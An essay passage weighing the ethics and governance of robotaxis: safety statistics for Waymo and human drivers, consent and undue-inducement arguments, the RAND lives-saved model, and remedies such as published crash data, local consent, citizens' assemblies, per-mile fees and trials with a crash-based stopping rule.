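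A pedestrian who never takes a robotaxi bears some risk without getting any rides, but she can still gain if the robotaxi replaces a more dangerous car. Waymo's cars have only 18 per cent as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers (0.67 per million miles against 3.77), so injuries fall as long as every 100 miles they drive replace at least 18 miles of human driving. That is easy to achieve, even though some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken the bus. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have to replace a mile of human driving with every mile it drove, and even one passenger who gave up the bus would increase expected injuries. By Hansson's test, Waymo's cars are therefore much easier to justify to a pedestrian than a fleet with a worse or hidden safety record, however full the cars are.

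Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, because some dangers appear only once it is in use. Individual consent to such an experiment is usually impossible, so his *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) offers sixteen conditions instead. They include careful monitoring, gradual expansion, a real possibility of stopping, approval by democratically legitimate bodies, and compensation for irreversible harm. People should also know about the experiment and be able to influence it and withdraw from it.

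San Francisco had a mixed record on these conditions in 2023. The DMV could stop the experiment, and it stopped Cruise's part 22 days after the dragging. But the commission had lifted the limits on paid service without setting a crash rate at which it would restore them, and Cruise did not keep the regulators properly informed. Residents could choose not to ride, but they still had to cross streets the cars used. Whether the approval was democratic depends on whether the state or the city government counts, since the governor had chosen the commissioners and the city had opposed the approval.

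Low fares also raise the question of undue inducement, which research ethicists have debated for decades. The Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of research ethics, warned against using excessive or improper rewards to get people's agreement. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued in 2004 that this worry is misplaced if an independent committee has already rejected studies with unreasonable risks, because a large payment can then only draw people into studies with reasonable ones. Scott Halpern and colleagues tested the worry that year by asking patients with high blood pressure whether they would join hypothetical drug trials. Higher payments made the patients more willing to take part but no less sensitive to the risks.

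A three-dollar discount is unlikely to overwhelm anyone's judgment either. The case for consent is weaker on Emanuel's condition that somebody independent has examined the risk beforehand, which Reynolds's remark suggests California had not fully done in 2023. Robotaxis also endanger people other than the rider who gets the discount, and no ethics committee would let a drug researcher pay one volunteer to accept a danger to somebody else.

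### The case for letting people ride

None of this justifies refusing a service to adults who want it. At the 2023 hearing, a resident of the Castro, San Francisco's historic gay neighbourhood, said that a car free of judgment, discrimination and beer felt much safer than one with a nervous human driver. Another speaker said that drivers could discriminate against queer, Black and trans passengers far more than a computer could, WardsAuto (2023) reported. Officials who overruled them for their own good would be claiming to know their lives better than they do.

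Markets also register how much people want something, while a vote counts a mild dislike and a strong need equally. Suppose that 100 of a town's 1,000 residents ride twice a week and gain $3 from each trip, and that the cars cause the other 900 a nuisance worth 50 cents a week each:

riders gain: 100 × 2 × $3 = $600 a week

others lose: 900 × $0.50 = $450 a week

A referendum could ban the cars by 900 votes to 100 even though the riders gain more than their neighbours lose. Minorities with unusual needs, such as blind people, who can't drive, have good reason to fear such a vote.

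If the nuisance in the same example were worth 80 cents, the others would lose $720 and the ban would make the town better off, but the riders would take the same number of trips. A company that reports only its ridership therefore can't show whether a ban would help or hurt the town.

The most serious argument for the companies concerns lives. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, modelled what would happen if the United States allowed self-driving cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, or waited until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. In the long run the early start saved more lives under every set of conditions they tried, and in many cases more than half a million. Cars that are slightly safer prevent some deaths at once. If they drove half the miles in a country with 40,000 road deaths a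 year, they would prevent about 2,000:

40,000 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 2,000

The cars can also improve with experience, so waiting may delay the improvement people are waiting for. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars have already passed the 75 per cent mark for injury crashes, so for Waymo the argument against waiting no longer depends on accepting mediocre cars.

One city's delay costs much less than the national figures suggest. A bill before the council in Washington, D.C., would cap driverless taxis at 800 across the city. Waymo's fleet averages roughly 1,000 miles per car each week, so 800 cars would drive about 42 million miles a year. With Waymo's record, and if every mile replaced human driving, they would prevent about 130 injury crashes a year:

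42 × (3.77 − 0.67) = 130

At the national death rate, human drivers would cause about one death every two years over that distance. Politicians who vote for another year's study ought to tell residents about these deaths and injuries, but the numbers are small enough that a city could reasonably spend a few months asking its residents before it decides.

A good result doesn't settle who may decide, however. A surgeon who is right about an operation still needs the patient's consent. The argument that autonomous cars save lives also works only once somebody has measured their safety. Anyone who accepted it on the word of Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, would have accepted it for the wrong fleet. In August 2023 he welcomed the permit as a choice of "progress" over a "tragic status quo", and within two months one of his company's cars had dragged a woman along the street.

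Voters can make the opposite mistake and reject a safer technology. Nine times as many Americans think the average human driver is safer than a driverless car as think the reverse, so a referendum could easily keep out a fleet that would have prevented some of their injuries. The decision would have input legitimacy but a bad result. Measuring consent by votes instead of rides would not make people better informed.

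### Remedies and what each would repair

Several reforms could narrow these gaps, and each deals with a different failure of the argument from use.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Published crash data | Riders and voters can learn the risk | People on the street still have no say |
| Local consent | Residents who don't ride get a say | Fear or a well-organised interest may decide |
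| Citizens' assembly | A cross-section of the public studies the evidence | A few dozen people speak for everyone else |
| Compensation for third parties | Injured people don't pay for someone else's cheap ride | Nobody has asked them beforehand |
| Trial with a stopping rule | A mistaken approval doesn't become permanent | Rare faults may not appear in time |

Published data has the longest record. The insurance institute's study of Waymo and the outside counts of Tesla's crashes both relied on federal crash reports. It is less certain that ordinary customers use such figures. When Los Angeles County made restaurants post hygiene grades in their windows in 1998, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that customers favoured better grades, that scores improved, and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about a fifth. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and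 traced the fall in admissions to an earlier salmonella outbreak that had inflated the starting figures. The grades were at least posted where customers would see them, unlike federal crash data, and a taxi app could do the same by showing a crash rate beside the fare.

The SELF DRIVE Act might add less than it appears to. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that the act would not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely, so the public might never see them.

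Local consent has worked best where officials asked early and the community could withdraw. Canada's nuclear waste organisation worked with volunteer communities for more than a decade before it chose a site in 2024, after both the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had agreed. Local consent is harder to apply to robotaxis, because the cars cross local boundaries and because a city that refuses them may be protecting its taxi drivers' jobs more than its pedestrians.

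The Washington bill would deal with both subjects together. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes the November version, which would limit each company to 200 cars, let ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively, and require 20 per cent of each fleet to be wheelchair-accessible by 2034. Companies could add more cars only if the council passed a new law. More than 80 people and organisations testified at a ten-hour hearing in July. Residents would get their say, but they would probably wait until at least 2028 for paid service, even if the council passed the bill this year.

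A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot, like a jury, that hears evidence and makes recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended in 2017 that the country relax its near-total ban on abortion, and two thirds of voters agreed the following year. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues described in 2021 how two English juries of 18 people each spent five days considering whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. The jurors mostly preferred accuracy for medical uses and explanations for hiring and criminal justice. However, organisers choose the experts, and a government can ignore the result.

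Injured people can be compensated without having agreed to anything in advance. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of 2018 requires the insurer of a self-driving car to pay an injured person directly, and lets it then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The law came years before any driverless taxi service, so there is little experience of how well it works. Under the Washington bill, the operator would legally be the driver, and the law would presume that the automated system was in control if it had been active in the 30 seconds before a crash.

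The bill would also charge companies 7.5 cents a mile. By the earlier estimate for San Francisco, an ordinary car does about $1.07 worth of harm per mile, half of it to other people. A fleet with 82 per cent less harm would still cost others about 10 cents a mile:

$1.07 × 0.5 × 0.18 = $0.10

The fee is therefore about the right size for a fleet as safe as Waymo's, but far too low for a fleet as dangerous as human drivers, which would cost other people 53 cents. A fee that depended on each company's crash record would give companies a reason to drive more safely. The money would go to public transport, retraining for drivers and transport for disabled people, so someone hit by a robotaxi would still have to claim from the company.

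Trials can let people judge from experience. Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre from January to July 2006, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Most residents had opposed the charge beforehand, but about 53 per cent voted for it in a September referendum. The city had switched the charge off before the vote, so voters were no longer defending an arrangement they already had. Though well designed, the trial did not settle who counted as affected. Several suburbs held their own votes, most of which went against the charge, and the national government restored it anyway.

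New York City's trial was much smaller. *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (Zipper, 2026) reports that the city let Waymo's eight-car pilot expire on 31 March 2026. The cars had specialists behind the wheel, and eight cars could have shown little about safety anyway. At 1,000 miles a week each, they would need almost two and a half years to drive a million miles, and human drivers average 3.77 injury crashes over that distance. The 75,000 driverless miles that the Washington bill requires before a company can apply for a commercial permit are also too few to show much about safety, since human drivers would average only 0.28 injury crashes over that distance.

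A fleet of 200 cars would cover a million miles in five weeks, which is enough for a useful rule. Suppose a city suspends any company with eight or more injury crashes in a million miles. If crashes happen independently, the Poisson formula gives the chance of a suspension.

| Fleet's true injury-crash rate | Chance of suspension within a million miles |
|---|---|
| Waymo's rate (0.67 per million miles) | less than 0.001% |
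| Same as human drivers (3.77) | 4% |
| Twice the human rate | 48% |
| Three times the human rate | 88% |

The rule would almost never punish a very safe fleet and would usually catch a very dangerous one. A fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would have an even chance of surviving the first million miles, but only about a one in four chance of surviving two million. The city should set the number before the trial begins, while nobody depends on the cars and no company can ask its customers to defend them.

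Crash counts would not have predicted Wuhan's outage, because the cars had run for months without all failing at once. For that kind of fault, a city needs the power to halt a fleet immediately. The Washington bill would give the transport department that power when the cars pose an imminent threat to public safety.
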